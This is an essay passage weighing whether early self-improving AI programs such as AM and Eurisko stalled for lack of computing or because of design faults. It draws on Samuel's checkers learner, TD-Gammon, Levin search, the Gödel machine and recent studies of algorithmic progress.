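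The frame problem gets worse when a program invents its own concepts. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so flipping the switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Shanahan replies that a logician can describe this effect in one line. But the example shows that "most things stay the same" is true only in a sensible vocabulary. People chose the vocabulary of Reiter's axioms, whereas Eurisko was supposed to develop its own.

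### Relevance in language models

Most of today's language models estimate relevance with a mechanism called attention. As the model processes each word, it computes a score for every earlier word in its input, and words with higher scores have more influence on the result. The scores come from numerical settings that training has adjusted to make the model better at predicting text, not from rules written by people. The model repeats this through many layers, so the context it picks up in one layer can change which words matter in the next. Dreyfus's regress stops at the trained settings, which need no further rule to interpret them.

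This design checks everything in the input, and it needs enormous computing power to do so. An input of 100,000 words requires about five billion scores for each set of attention calculations. If each score takes 128 multiplications, a one-MIPS machine would need at least a week for one set, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of sets. Nobody could have run such a model on Lenat's computers, even if they had known the design.

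Whether attention solves the wider frame problem depends on what counts as a solution. By McDermott's standard, a model that usually picks out what matters has solved much of it, although an irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem could mislead at least the earlier models. Fodor wanted to know how a system that reasons over sentence-like beliefs could pick out what matters, and neural networks don't show how because they don't work that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers argue the problem arises for neural networks too. It does return in practice when the relevant fact lies outside the input, because the model must work out what to look for before it can search.

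## Could another design have improved itself on the same machines?

Language models need far more computing than Lenat had, but some smaller learning programs did not. Two of them, one in the 1950s and one in the early 1990s, taught themselves board games on computers their builders could afford. They are the best evidence from the period about what a different design could have achieved.

### Samuel's checkers program

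*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that improved by playing against a version of itself. The program searched ahead and scored positions with a formula that added up their features, each multiplied by a weight. It learned the weights and which features to use, choosing 16 at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied. The formula also counted each side's pieces, and the program could not change that part.

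In self-play, one player, Alpha, adjusted its formula after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. The program treated three losses by Alpha as a sign that its formula was changing in the wrong direction, and set the weight of the formula's leading feature to zero.

During a game, Alpha adjusted the formula to bring its initial score for a position closer to the score it got by playing on and looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in favour of the position and less to those that had counted against it.

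The program was therefore judging the formula by the formula itself, which could have gone wrong as Eurisko's scores did with H59. Samuel noticed that a useless formula could pass the test if it always gave the same value, for example by counting the squares on the board. The fixed count of pieces prevented this.

Alpha started its first series of 28 games with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally. It played extremely poorly at first, but by the end was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, and Alpha lost five of the last seven games to Beta. Samuel then made four main changes to the procedure, including replacing features only a quarter as often. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, drew 6 and lost 4. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during some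 of the second.

Samuel reported that his checkers program could learn to play better than he did in eight or ten hours on an IBM 704. One of his timings, 16 instructions in 408 microseconds, implies about 40,000 instructions a second, or about 1.4 billion in ten hours. A Dolphin running 200,000 instructions a second could have finished that many in about two hours, compared with the 1,300 hours Eurisko had for fleet design.

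Samuel had also tried a simpler method that ran into the machine's limits. The program saved positions with their scores and looked them up in later games. With 53,000 positions stored, it played openings well but was still weak in the middle game, and Samuel estimated that it needed at least 20 times as many. That would have taken about four million words of storage, and he thought the 704 could search only about one million effectively. Learning a formula avoided this problem because the formula stayed the same size however many games the program played.

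But the program could not add features to Samuel's list of 38. It had plenty to search, since there are about 22 billion ways to pick 16 features from that list. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to do this. He thought his tests had reached the point of diminishing returns.

Its later record suggests that he was right about the need for a better method. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, quoting Schaeffer's book on computer checkers, says that the program became famous for beating Robert Nealey in 1962, but that Nealey was not the master IBM claimed and made a beginner's mistake. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. The program played the rematch on an IBM 7094, which could do 250,000 additions a second. In 1966 it lost all eight games against the two players in the world championship match. By the time of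 his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel had developed a different way of combining features. The program played much better, but it still could not beat masters.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built a backgammon program that could form its own features. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network whose input was the number of each player's pieces at every point on the board. The network passed these numbers through a layer of "hidden" units, each computing a weighted combination of them, and used the results to estimate each side's chances of winning. The program scored every legal move this way and played the best one.

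Its training signal came from the difference between successive estimates. If the network gave White a 60% chance of winning and then, one move later, only 50%, it changed its weights to lower the earlier estimate. In symbols, if *Y*ₜ is the estimate at move *t*, the change in the weights *w* is:

*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *t*, of λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ

Here α sets the step size, and ∇*Y*ₖ gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at move *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction weaker for older moves. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Samuel's program also learned from differences between scores, but Tesauro's corrections all ultimately depended on who had won.

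The network began with random weights and played both sides, so the early games were terrible and could last thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. The best network of this kind had 40 hidden units and was a strong intermediate player after 200,000 games. It matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features he had designed. Some of the hidden units had developed patterns that a human designer might have chosen as features, which is what Samuel had wanted.

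Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and these versions reached master level:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players | 51 | 13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players | 38 | 7 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | 1 |

These samples are small, and backgammon involves a lot of luck. Version 2.0 also searched further ahead, so more training was not the only change. The change in how experts played is better evidence of the program's strength. For 30 years nearly all of them had played three of the opening rolls one way, but nearly all switched after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move.

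IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* reports 300,000 training games in a month, while *TD-Gammon* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports 1.5 million for version 2.1. The figures may be for different versions.

Eurisko's machines could probably have trained the simplest network, though slowly. Assuming 200 inputs and 40 hidden units, it would have had about 8,000 connections. A game lasted about 55 moves, with some 20 options to score at each. Playing 200,000 games and updating the weights would take roughly 2.5 trillion multiplications. At ten instructions for each, a one-MIPS machine would need nearly ten months and a Dolphin about four years. That was a long run for the early 1980s but not an absurd one, since Eurisko's chip-design work took about a year and a half of Dolphin time.

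A researcher in 1980 who wanted the strongest program, however, would have done better with the approach Hans Berliner used for BKG in the 1970s. Tesauro rates BKG between strong intermediate and advanced, slightly above his network that learned from the bare board. Robertie estimates that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game to the best humans, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 for TD-Gammon 1.0. Nielsen made a similar guess about Deep Blue's approach and AlphaZero's.

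Backgammon also suited this method unusually well. Tesauro pointed out that the dice made the network try varied positions and helped games end even when both sides played at random. Because of the dice, a small change in a position also usually changed the chance of winning only slightly, which is easier for a network to learn. He doubted that the method would work as well in chess or Go. AlphaZero later mastered both, but with far more computing.

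Backgammon games also take little computing to simulate. A Traveller battle took 2 to 30 minutes, so 200,000 of them would have taken one Dolphin between nine months and eleven years, not counting any time for learning. Scarce computing would therefore have been a serious obstacle in fleet design, even to a good learning program. AM's obstacle was different, because its work in mathematics produced no winner to learn from.

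TD-Gammon and Samuel's program improved over many rounds with the computing available to them, and in self-play each gain also produced a stronger opponent to learn from. This is evidence for the architectural-error explanation, since a different design made good use of modest machines. But the evidence covers only skill at one game. The formula that changed TD-Gammon's weights stayed the same throughout training, and nothing the program learned could improve it. Samuel and Tesauro made any necessary changes to the learning procedure themselves.

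### The 1989 digit reader

Giving an old learning program modern methods is a more direct way to measure what a better design could have done. In *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this with a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned his work into exercises for students.

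The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 adjustable weights, and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, while Karpathy's copy trained in 90 seconds on his laptop. The copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original. The match is only approximate because the original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken images from a larger collection.

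He kept the number of images and the size of the network, and changed the training in stages. A modern way of measuring error eliminated mistakes on the training images but raised the test errors to 87, so the network was memorising. A newer method of adjusting the weights brought them down to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, so that the network saw more varied examples, cut them to 43. Finally, he randomly switched off some units during training, which discourages memorising, and gave the units a simpler response function. That left 32 errors, about 60% fewer than he had started with. He also tried the old methods with 50,000 images, and then the new methods with 50,000:

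| Test errors out of 2,007 | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 methods** | 82 | 54 |
| **Modern methods** | 32 | 24 |

Better methods helped more than a sevenfold increase in data did, and they also needed less computing. On the 1989 workstation, the modern training on the small set would have taken almost 12 days, while the old training on the large set, which Karpathy ran for 100 passes, would have taken about three months. The gains from better methods and more data were nearly independent, unlike in the SAT experiment, where better algorithms and faster hardware reinforced each other. If each had cut the errors by the same proportion with or without the other, about 21 errors would have remained, close to the actual 24.

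Karpathy judged all his changes on the same test images, which probably makes the modern methods look a little better than they are, and with so few errors, the difference between 32 and 24 could be partly luck. He also had 33 years of other people's research to draw on. Researchers in 1989 would have had to find these methods themselves, with each trial taking three to twelve days instead of a few minutes. That supports Moravec's point that computing power helps people discover methods as well as run them. But a dozen trials at that speed would have taken one to five months, which a laboratory could have managed if it had known what to try.

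Computing power still set a limit. After these changes Karpathy was running out of easy improvements, and he thought further large gains would have needed a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. He also built a tiny transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with about as many weights as the 1989 network, but it could not match the older design.

### A transformer on a PDP-11

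Transformers can run on still older machines. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that a programmer named Damien trained one on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. According to the developer site daily.dev, the model fitted into 32 kilobytes of memory and took 5.5 minutes to train on a real machine. BestHub's *Training a Transformer on a 1970s PDP‑11 Takes Only 5.5 Minutes* says it had 1,216 weights and learned to reverse lists of digits perfectly.

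To make it fit, Damien replaced ordinary decimal arithmetic with whole-number approximations and looked up logarithms in a table. The usual modern method of adjusting the weights needed too much memory, so he tuned the step size for each layer by hand. Feedbagel's *XORTRAN* describes a similar project, a small neural network for the PDP-11 and the 1965 IBM 1130. The developer expects training on the IBM to take about half an hour, but has no fully working machine to test it on.

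These projects show that the basic learning methods could have run decades before anyone thought of them. But they are weak evidence that the methods would have been useful, because a programmer can reverse a list in a few lines of code.

### Levin search

Some designs are far more general than any of these, and their authors proved that they would work given enough time. The mathematician Leonid Levin published one in 1973. It solves any problem whose answers a computer can check, by running every possible program at once and giving shorter programs more of the time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share. If a program *l* bits long can find and check the answer in *t* steps, the whole search takes at most about:

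2ˡ × *t* steps

So Levin search is slower than the best program for the job by a fixed factor, which does not grow as the problem gets larger. In that sense no other method can beat it by much. The trouble is the size of the factor. The table assumes a program that takes 1,000 steps:

| Length of program | On a one-MIPS machine | On a modern core |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
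| 40 bits | 35 years | 30 hours |
| 60 bits | 37 million years | 3,700 years |

A line of code with 40 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 32, is 200 bits long. A million-fold increase in speed adds only 20 bits, or four characters, to the length the search can reach.

Levin search can also be made to learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving programs since the 1980s, and his colleagues let the search favour instructions that had appeared in earlier solutions. If reusing an old routine cuts the effective length of a 60-bit program to 35 bits, the search becomes 33 million times faster. Eurisko's new slots were meant to speed up its search in the same way. But Levin search still has to find the first useful routines without this help, and the speedup depends on later problems resembling earlier ones.

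### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which comes closer than any of these designs to what Lenat wanted from Eurisko. It is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a goal and axioms describing its hardware, code and surroundings. While one part works on ordinary tasks, another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change.

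Unlike Eurisko, whose edits to its control loop always produced bugs, a Gödel machine would reject a harmful edit because, if its axioms were correct, it could never prove the edit useful. It would also avoid getting stuck with a change that helped now but blocked better ones later, because the proof has to compare making the change now with waiting. Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof implies that some useful changes could not be proved useful, and the machine would have to ignore them.

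Most of the computing would go into finding the proofs. Schmidhuber suggested starting with a method related to Levin search, which tries out programs that write proofs. If the shortest suitable program were 200 characters long, or 1,000 bits, the search could take about 10³⁰¹ steps for each step the program needed. A better theorem prover would reduce this, but the statements are very hard to prove. EQP's five-week search concerned only three short equations, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove something about an entire program, the computer it runs on and everything expected to happen next.

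More computing would not supply correct axioms, which people can write for a board game but not for most of the world. Where correct axioms are available, though, nothing in the logic of Levin search or the Gödel machine makes them stall, and too little computing explains why neither led to lasting self-improvement. This shortage is far larger than the one Moravec described. His million-fold increase would have been more than enough for TD-Gammon, but it would hardly have helped a Gödel machine that searched blindly for its proofs. Later researchers who wanted a program to rewrite itself with a practical amount of computing, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, stopped requiring proof that a change was an improvement and tested the changes instead.

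## Can the two causes be separated?

TD-Gammon made good use of slow machines, and AlphaZero did far more with fast ones. When the value of a better design depends on the computer, and vice versa, there may be no single answer to how much of the stall each cause explains.

### The order of the changes

The numbers in this table are invented. They score a self-improving program by the number of useful changes it makes before it stalls.

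| | Old computing | New computing |
|---|---|---|
| **Old design** | 1 | 2 |
| **New design** | 4 | 100 |

Changing both the computer and the design raises the score by 99 points. If the faster computer comes first, it adds 1 point and the new design then adds 98. If the new design comes first, it adds 3 points and the faster computer then adds 96. The gain credited to computing is therefore 1 point or 96, depending on the order, even though the four scores are the same.

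Averaging the two orders gives 48.5 points to computing and 50.5 to design. These averages, called Shapley values, always add up to the total gain. Computing alone adds 1 point and design alone adds 3. The other 95 appear only when both change, and the method splits them equally by convention, so the nearly even result is not a discovery about the program. The result also depends on the unit. If we measure each gain as a ratio instead of in points, the same method gives computing 42% of the credit and design 58%.

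In the SAT experiment, newer solvers on a newer computer solved 138 more problems. Under the convention, the computer accounts for 62 of these and the solvers for 76. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the convention to improvements in programs that label images. Better algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from one well-known network to another, but only 25% of the improvement from that second network to a later one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) credited 60 to 95% of the gains to computing and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

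### Do real gains interact?

Researchers often measure how much better a new design is by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old design needs ten times as much computing to reach the same performance, the new one has a gain of ten. Ho and colleagues' estimates implied a gain of about 22,000 for language models between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from.

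They first took a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Each component made less than a twofold difference. For example, a better way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and different schedules for adjusting the step size during training gave less than a 1.05-fold gain.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The LSTM was a leading type of language network before the transformer. It reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back at each earlier word directly. For each type, they fitted a curve of the form:

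loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is the computing used in training, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts text. The part of the loss that no network could remove was set at 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improved faster as computing grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing multiplies this ratio by about 1.9.

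The other gain that depended on scale came from dividing the computing budget differently. With ten times as much computing, researchers who followed a rule published in 2020 would make the network about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. A correction in 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling, increases both by about 3.2 times. Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the largest computing budgets of 2023:

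| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Did it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other changes combined | 2.6 | Little or not at all |
| All together | 3,360 | |

Counted in doublings, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. With only 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, all the changes together might give a gain of about 20. The better networks, like the new design in the invented table, helped much more on a bigger computer.

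The baseline also affects how much progress is credited to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers with the same improved design. Compared with an LSTM, their algorithmic efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it doesn't grow at all, because the improved design's advantage is always a factor of two. The apparent growth comes entirely from more computing, since the design stays the same.

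These totals are very uncertain. In their ICML 2026 version, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the current total to 485 or 35,860, and one method of calculation gives a much wider range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude and for neglecting better data and later stages of training. It adds that AI abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

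The dependence on scale could also be stronger than they found. They assumed a fixed gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 at large scales, and these gains grew with the amount of computing.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead attributes efficiency gains largely to many small changes. But Gundlach and colleagues found that small changes add up to less than expected. On small networks, multiplying the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They suggest that an old component works worse in a new network than it did among the parts it was designed for, so replacing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributes.

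Other studies divide the credit differently. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. It estimates only a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that all developers share, but finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures to remove the gains that depend on scale, which lowers its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress from 0.99 to 0.09 a year. The drop shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of measure, but it is not independent evidence that Gundlach and colleagues are right.

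Some improvements interact much less. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven network designs from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of training text from the same years. Adding a fixed effect for each design to one for each collection explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The other 12% includes random noise as well as interaction, so the effects of design and training text look fairly separate in this case.

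The effects of design and text look less separate in Patel and Han's estimates of computing saved. The designs alone gave a 3.7-fold gain and the text alone gave a 12-fold gain, which would multiply to 44-fold if the two were independent. But they put the joint gain at 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. They also kept computing the same across the grid, so they could not see how much a design gains from a larger machine. They think better designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of computing usable.

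### How scarcity shaped the designs

Researchers choose designs that suit the machines they have, so the invented table is wrong to treat computing and design as independent. Moravec complained of this again in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, where he blamed slow machines for creating problems where none existed.

Writing rules by hand was a sensible way to use a machine with little memory, because a rule of a few lines could replace hundreds of examples. Once Interlisp had loaded, AM had about 116K words of ordinary memory left, or roughly half a megabyte. The desk encyclopedia that Lenat later chose for Cyc would have taken about 12 megabytes as plain text, at six characters a word.

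Learning programs could be compact too, because they can read their examples one at a time from a tape or disk and keep only what they have learned. The simplest TD-Gammon network had about 8,000 weights, which would fit into 32 kilobytes at four bytes each. Small memories therefore help explain why researchers chose hand-written rules, but did not make that choice necessary.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers did not widely accept the networks until decades later. Ordinary processors were slow at the matrix multiplications the networks need, because data has to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Graphics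 processors, built for video games and animation, can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

According to Hooker, the same lottery favoured symbolic AI. Lisp and Prolog were good for writing logical rules but cumbersome for neural networks, and most of the special AI computers built in the 1980s and early 1990s suited these languages. This complicates the compute-scarcity explanation, because AM and Eurisko ran into trouble even though both were written in Lisp and Eurisko ran on a Lisp computer. Their hardware may still have been too slow, but it was not designed for a rival approach.

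Hooker overstates her case when she writes that it was impossible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. The 1989 digit reader had several layers and trained on a workstation in three days. She acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to the present, warning that hardware optimised for transformers could cause researchers to neglect designs that might be better in the long run.

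Scarce computing can also hide a good design, because its advantage may not show in a small test. If we extend Gundlach and colleagues' two curves to smaller amounts of computing, they cross at about 10¹³ operations. Below that, the LSTM would do at least as well as the transformer. A machine performing a million operations a second would need nearly four months to perform that many. The crossing point is only a rough illustration, because it is far below the range they used for the fit. Still, a laboratory in the 1980s could have tried the better design and rejected it for good reasons.

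What Eurisko would have done on a faster machine is therefore a different question from what Lenat would have built if he had owned one. Suppose that, in the invented example, fast computers would have led researchers to the new design. Faster computing would then have been responsible for all 99 points, even though it adds only 1 point to the old program. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this influence in its economic model of AI progress, in which computing for experiments helps produce better algorithms. The model also includes an influence in the other direction, since AI that is more useful to the economy helps pay for more computing.

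### Faults that faster machines would not fix

We can still tell the two causes apart for some faults by asking how much extra computing would make up for them. An LSTM would need about 352 times as much computing to match an early transformer at 2023 scale. For Soar's general chunks, the extra computing needed grows about fourfold with each move added to the path. Gundlach and colleagues point out that when an algorithm's performance reaches a plateau, it may be unable to match a better algorithm with any finite amount of computing.

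If Haase was right about CANONIZE, AM's failure of closure was a design fault that a faster computer would not have fixed. The Yale shooting problem is another such fault, because a faster computer would reach the same result.

But even from a fault like this, we can't tell what share of the stall the design explains. Suppose we change the invented scores so that the old design scores 1 on both computers, while the new design scores 1 on the old computer and 100 on the new one. Neither more computing nor a repaired design raises the score on its own, so the average gives each cause 49.5 points. AM could have been in this position, because with closure the number of its concepts would have grown exponentially.

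We can often tell whether more computing would have fixed a particular fault, but to divide the overall blame between computing and design by percentage, we have to choose a convention for weighing the faults.

### Funding, people and code

Some of the shortage of computing came from funding decisions. In his replies to commentators, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec recalled that even the national weather service had to make do with cheaper machines than the weapons laboratories and the code-breakers at the National Security Agency. The supercomputers that played chess did so only while being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. Moravec (1998) writes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that by the 1990s much AI research was running on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Faster computers already existed, so better-funded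 researchers could have run the old programs for longer or on faster hardware.

Many groups competed to improve chess programs and SAT solvers, but very few people worked on AM and Eurisko. Lenat wrote most of the code, with help from Greiner and a few others. The code was hard to get, which would have made it difficult for others to run the rigorous tests that Dietterich wanted. More researchers might have found the fault in CANONIZE sooner or repaired Eurisko's control loop, or they might equally have confirmed that the design was a dead end.

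Lenat began Cyc in 1984, about eight years after he conceived Eurisko. This raises doubts about whether Eurisko stalled at all. It failed at some things, such as improving its control loop, but no published record shows its useful discoveries levelling off over a long run. Lenat may have abandoned a program that was still improving slowly.

However, he left because he thought discovery programs knew too little, so the program's difficulties contributed to his move. A lack of funding or colleagues also cannot explain why AM's hit rate fell while the program was running. These causes are a better explanation for the lack of repairs than for the faults themselves.

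Including more causes makes any division of blame even more arbitrary, because the division depends on the order in which the causes are changed. Two causes can be changed in two orders, three in six, and four in 24.

### Experiments that could still be run

The original code is public, so some of the missing comparisons are now possible. The table lists five, each designed to test a particular claim.

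| Experiment | Result that would favour scarce computing or knowledge | Result that would favour a design fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run unaltered Eurisko on fleet design for 1, 10 and 100 times its original 1,300 hours | It keeps finding better fleets, and takes less time to adapt after each change of rules | It stops improving, or takes as long to adapt as before |
| Repair only CANONIZE in AM, and run both versions for short and long periods | The original also makes new steps like the one to numbers when it runs for longer | Only the repaired version makes them |
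| Record AM's hit rate and the length of its definitions throughout a long run | The hit rate levels off at a useful value | The hit rate keeps falling as definitions grow |
| Start AM with 115, 1,000 and 10,000 concepts | More starting knowledge keeps the hit rate high for longer | The hit rate falls just as quickly |
| Give a learning program of the period Eurisko's computing budget for fleet design | It also stops improving early | It keeps improving when Eurisko would have stopped |

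By the earlier estimate for Medley, a run a hundred times as long as Eurisko's original work would take about two to ten days. The experimenters could repeat the run on several processors to see how much the result depended on luck. They should also change the rules of the game several times, as the Traveller organisers did before the 1982 tournament. Otherwise the program might stop improving because it had found the best possible fleet. If it were improving itself, it should need fewer simulated battles to master each new set of rules.

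A language model could stand in for Lenat in a second set of runs, since it could do the 100,000 or more reviews that no person would have time for. But the model might also contribute knowledge that neither Lenat nor Eurisko had, so the experimenters would need a third set of runs in which the reviewer deleted the same number of heuristics at random. If random deletion worked as well as the model's choices, Lenat's judgement probably mattered less than he thought.

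AM is harder to score because no contest decides which of its concepts are better. Mathematicians could rate the concepts without seeing Lenat's helpful names or knowing which version of the program had produced them. To test Dietterich's hypothesis that the heuristics hardly mattered, the experimenters could also run a version that picked its tasks and operations at random. If that version found nearly as many good concepts in the same time, AM's success depended more on its concept-creating operations than on its guidance.

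Repairing one fault at a time could give misleading results, as it did when Gundlach and colleagues replaced single components. A repaired CANONIZE might produce nothing useful until AM also had shorter definitions and a better test of which concepts were worth keeping. Testing every combination of these three repairs would take eight runs, or 16 with both a short and a long run for each. If one repair helped regardless of which others were made, it would be a strong candidate for the main fault. If AM improved only with all three repairs and a long run, the stall would have had several causes, all of which had to be fixed.

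The learning program in the last row would have two megabytes of memory and at most 39,000 simulated battles, about a fifth the number of games TD-Gammon's simplest network played. Hindsight would be hard to keep out of this experiment, so the builders would have to use only methods published by 1983 and settle on the design before trying it on the game. They could use Samuel's method of adjusting a formula through self-play, which he published in 1959. If the learning program beat Eurisko, we would know that a better design had been available to researchers of the period, but not whether any of them would have thought to use it for this game.

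## What does each explanation predict about modern systems?

Until someone runs those experiments, most measurements of what computing and design contribute will come from modern AI, and these bear only indirectly on the old programs. Eurisko could have stalled for lack of computing even if today's systems mainly lack good ideas, or the other way round. The two explanations predict something about modern systems only if we assume that whatever mainly held AI back in the 1980s still does.

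If the main limit was computing, AI should improve about as fast as the computing used to train it grows, and hardly at all when that computing stays the same. Hand-built additions should matter little, because a larger system can do without them. AI should also get better at improving AI as computers get more powerful. If the main limit was design, a new method should bring large gains with the same computing, and a system that keeps one of the symbolic programs' design faults should stall however large it is.

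| Observation | Does compute-scarcity predict it? | Does architectural-error predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| New designs on new computers far outperform AM and Eurisko | Yes | Yes |
| A well-designed system improves with more computing | Yes | Yes |
| Learning overtakes hand-written knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Better methods bring large gains at fixed computing | No | Yes |
| Some hand-built additions matter a great deal, even to a strong system | No | Yes |
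| Systems with the old faults stall at any size | No | Yes |
| Self-improvement strengthens with more computing alone | Yes | No |

Both explanations predict the first three observations, so those observations don't favor either one. The success of learning over hand-written knowledge fits the design explanation as well as the computing one, because people who blame the old designs usually count hand-written knowledge among their faults.

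### Training computing and better methods

The amount of computing used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. To compare this with progress in methods, researchers estimate how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same ability. They need a measure of ability that covers many years, but most tests become too easy within a year or two.

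Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score depends on its ability *C* and the difficulty *D* of the test:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

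They then related ability to the training computing *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*k* measures the benefit of more computing, and *b* covers everything else, including better algorithms and better data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share a training method. Using the average *k* of 0.168, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so reaching the same ability took about one-sixth as much computing each year as the year before (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6). If training computing had stopped growing, ability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, instead of 0.55.

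By the same formula, a four- to fivefold increase in computing adds 0.23 to 0.27 units. The central estimate therefore divides progress almost equally between computing and methods. But *b* is whatever remains after subtracting the effect of computing, so the division depends heavily on which family supplies *k*:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of progress from better methods |
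|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 73% |

With statistical error included, the yearly efficiency gain could be anywhere from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Other estimates differ as widely. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a threefold gain a year. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho guesses that the gain is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. That estimate is based on models that reached a given ability with less computing than any earlier model, and many of them were catching up with abilities that larger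 models already had.

The Epoch AI newsletter also makes a more direct comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, a model from 2020. The two took about the same amount of computing to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of some 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The architectural-error explanation predicts this kind of improvement when computing stays fixed.

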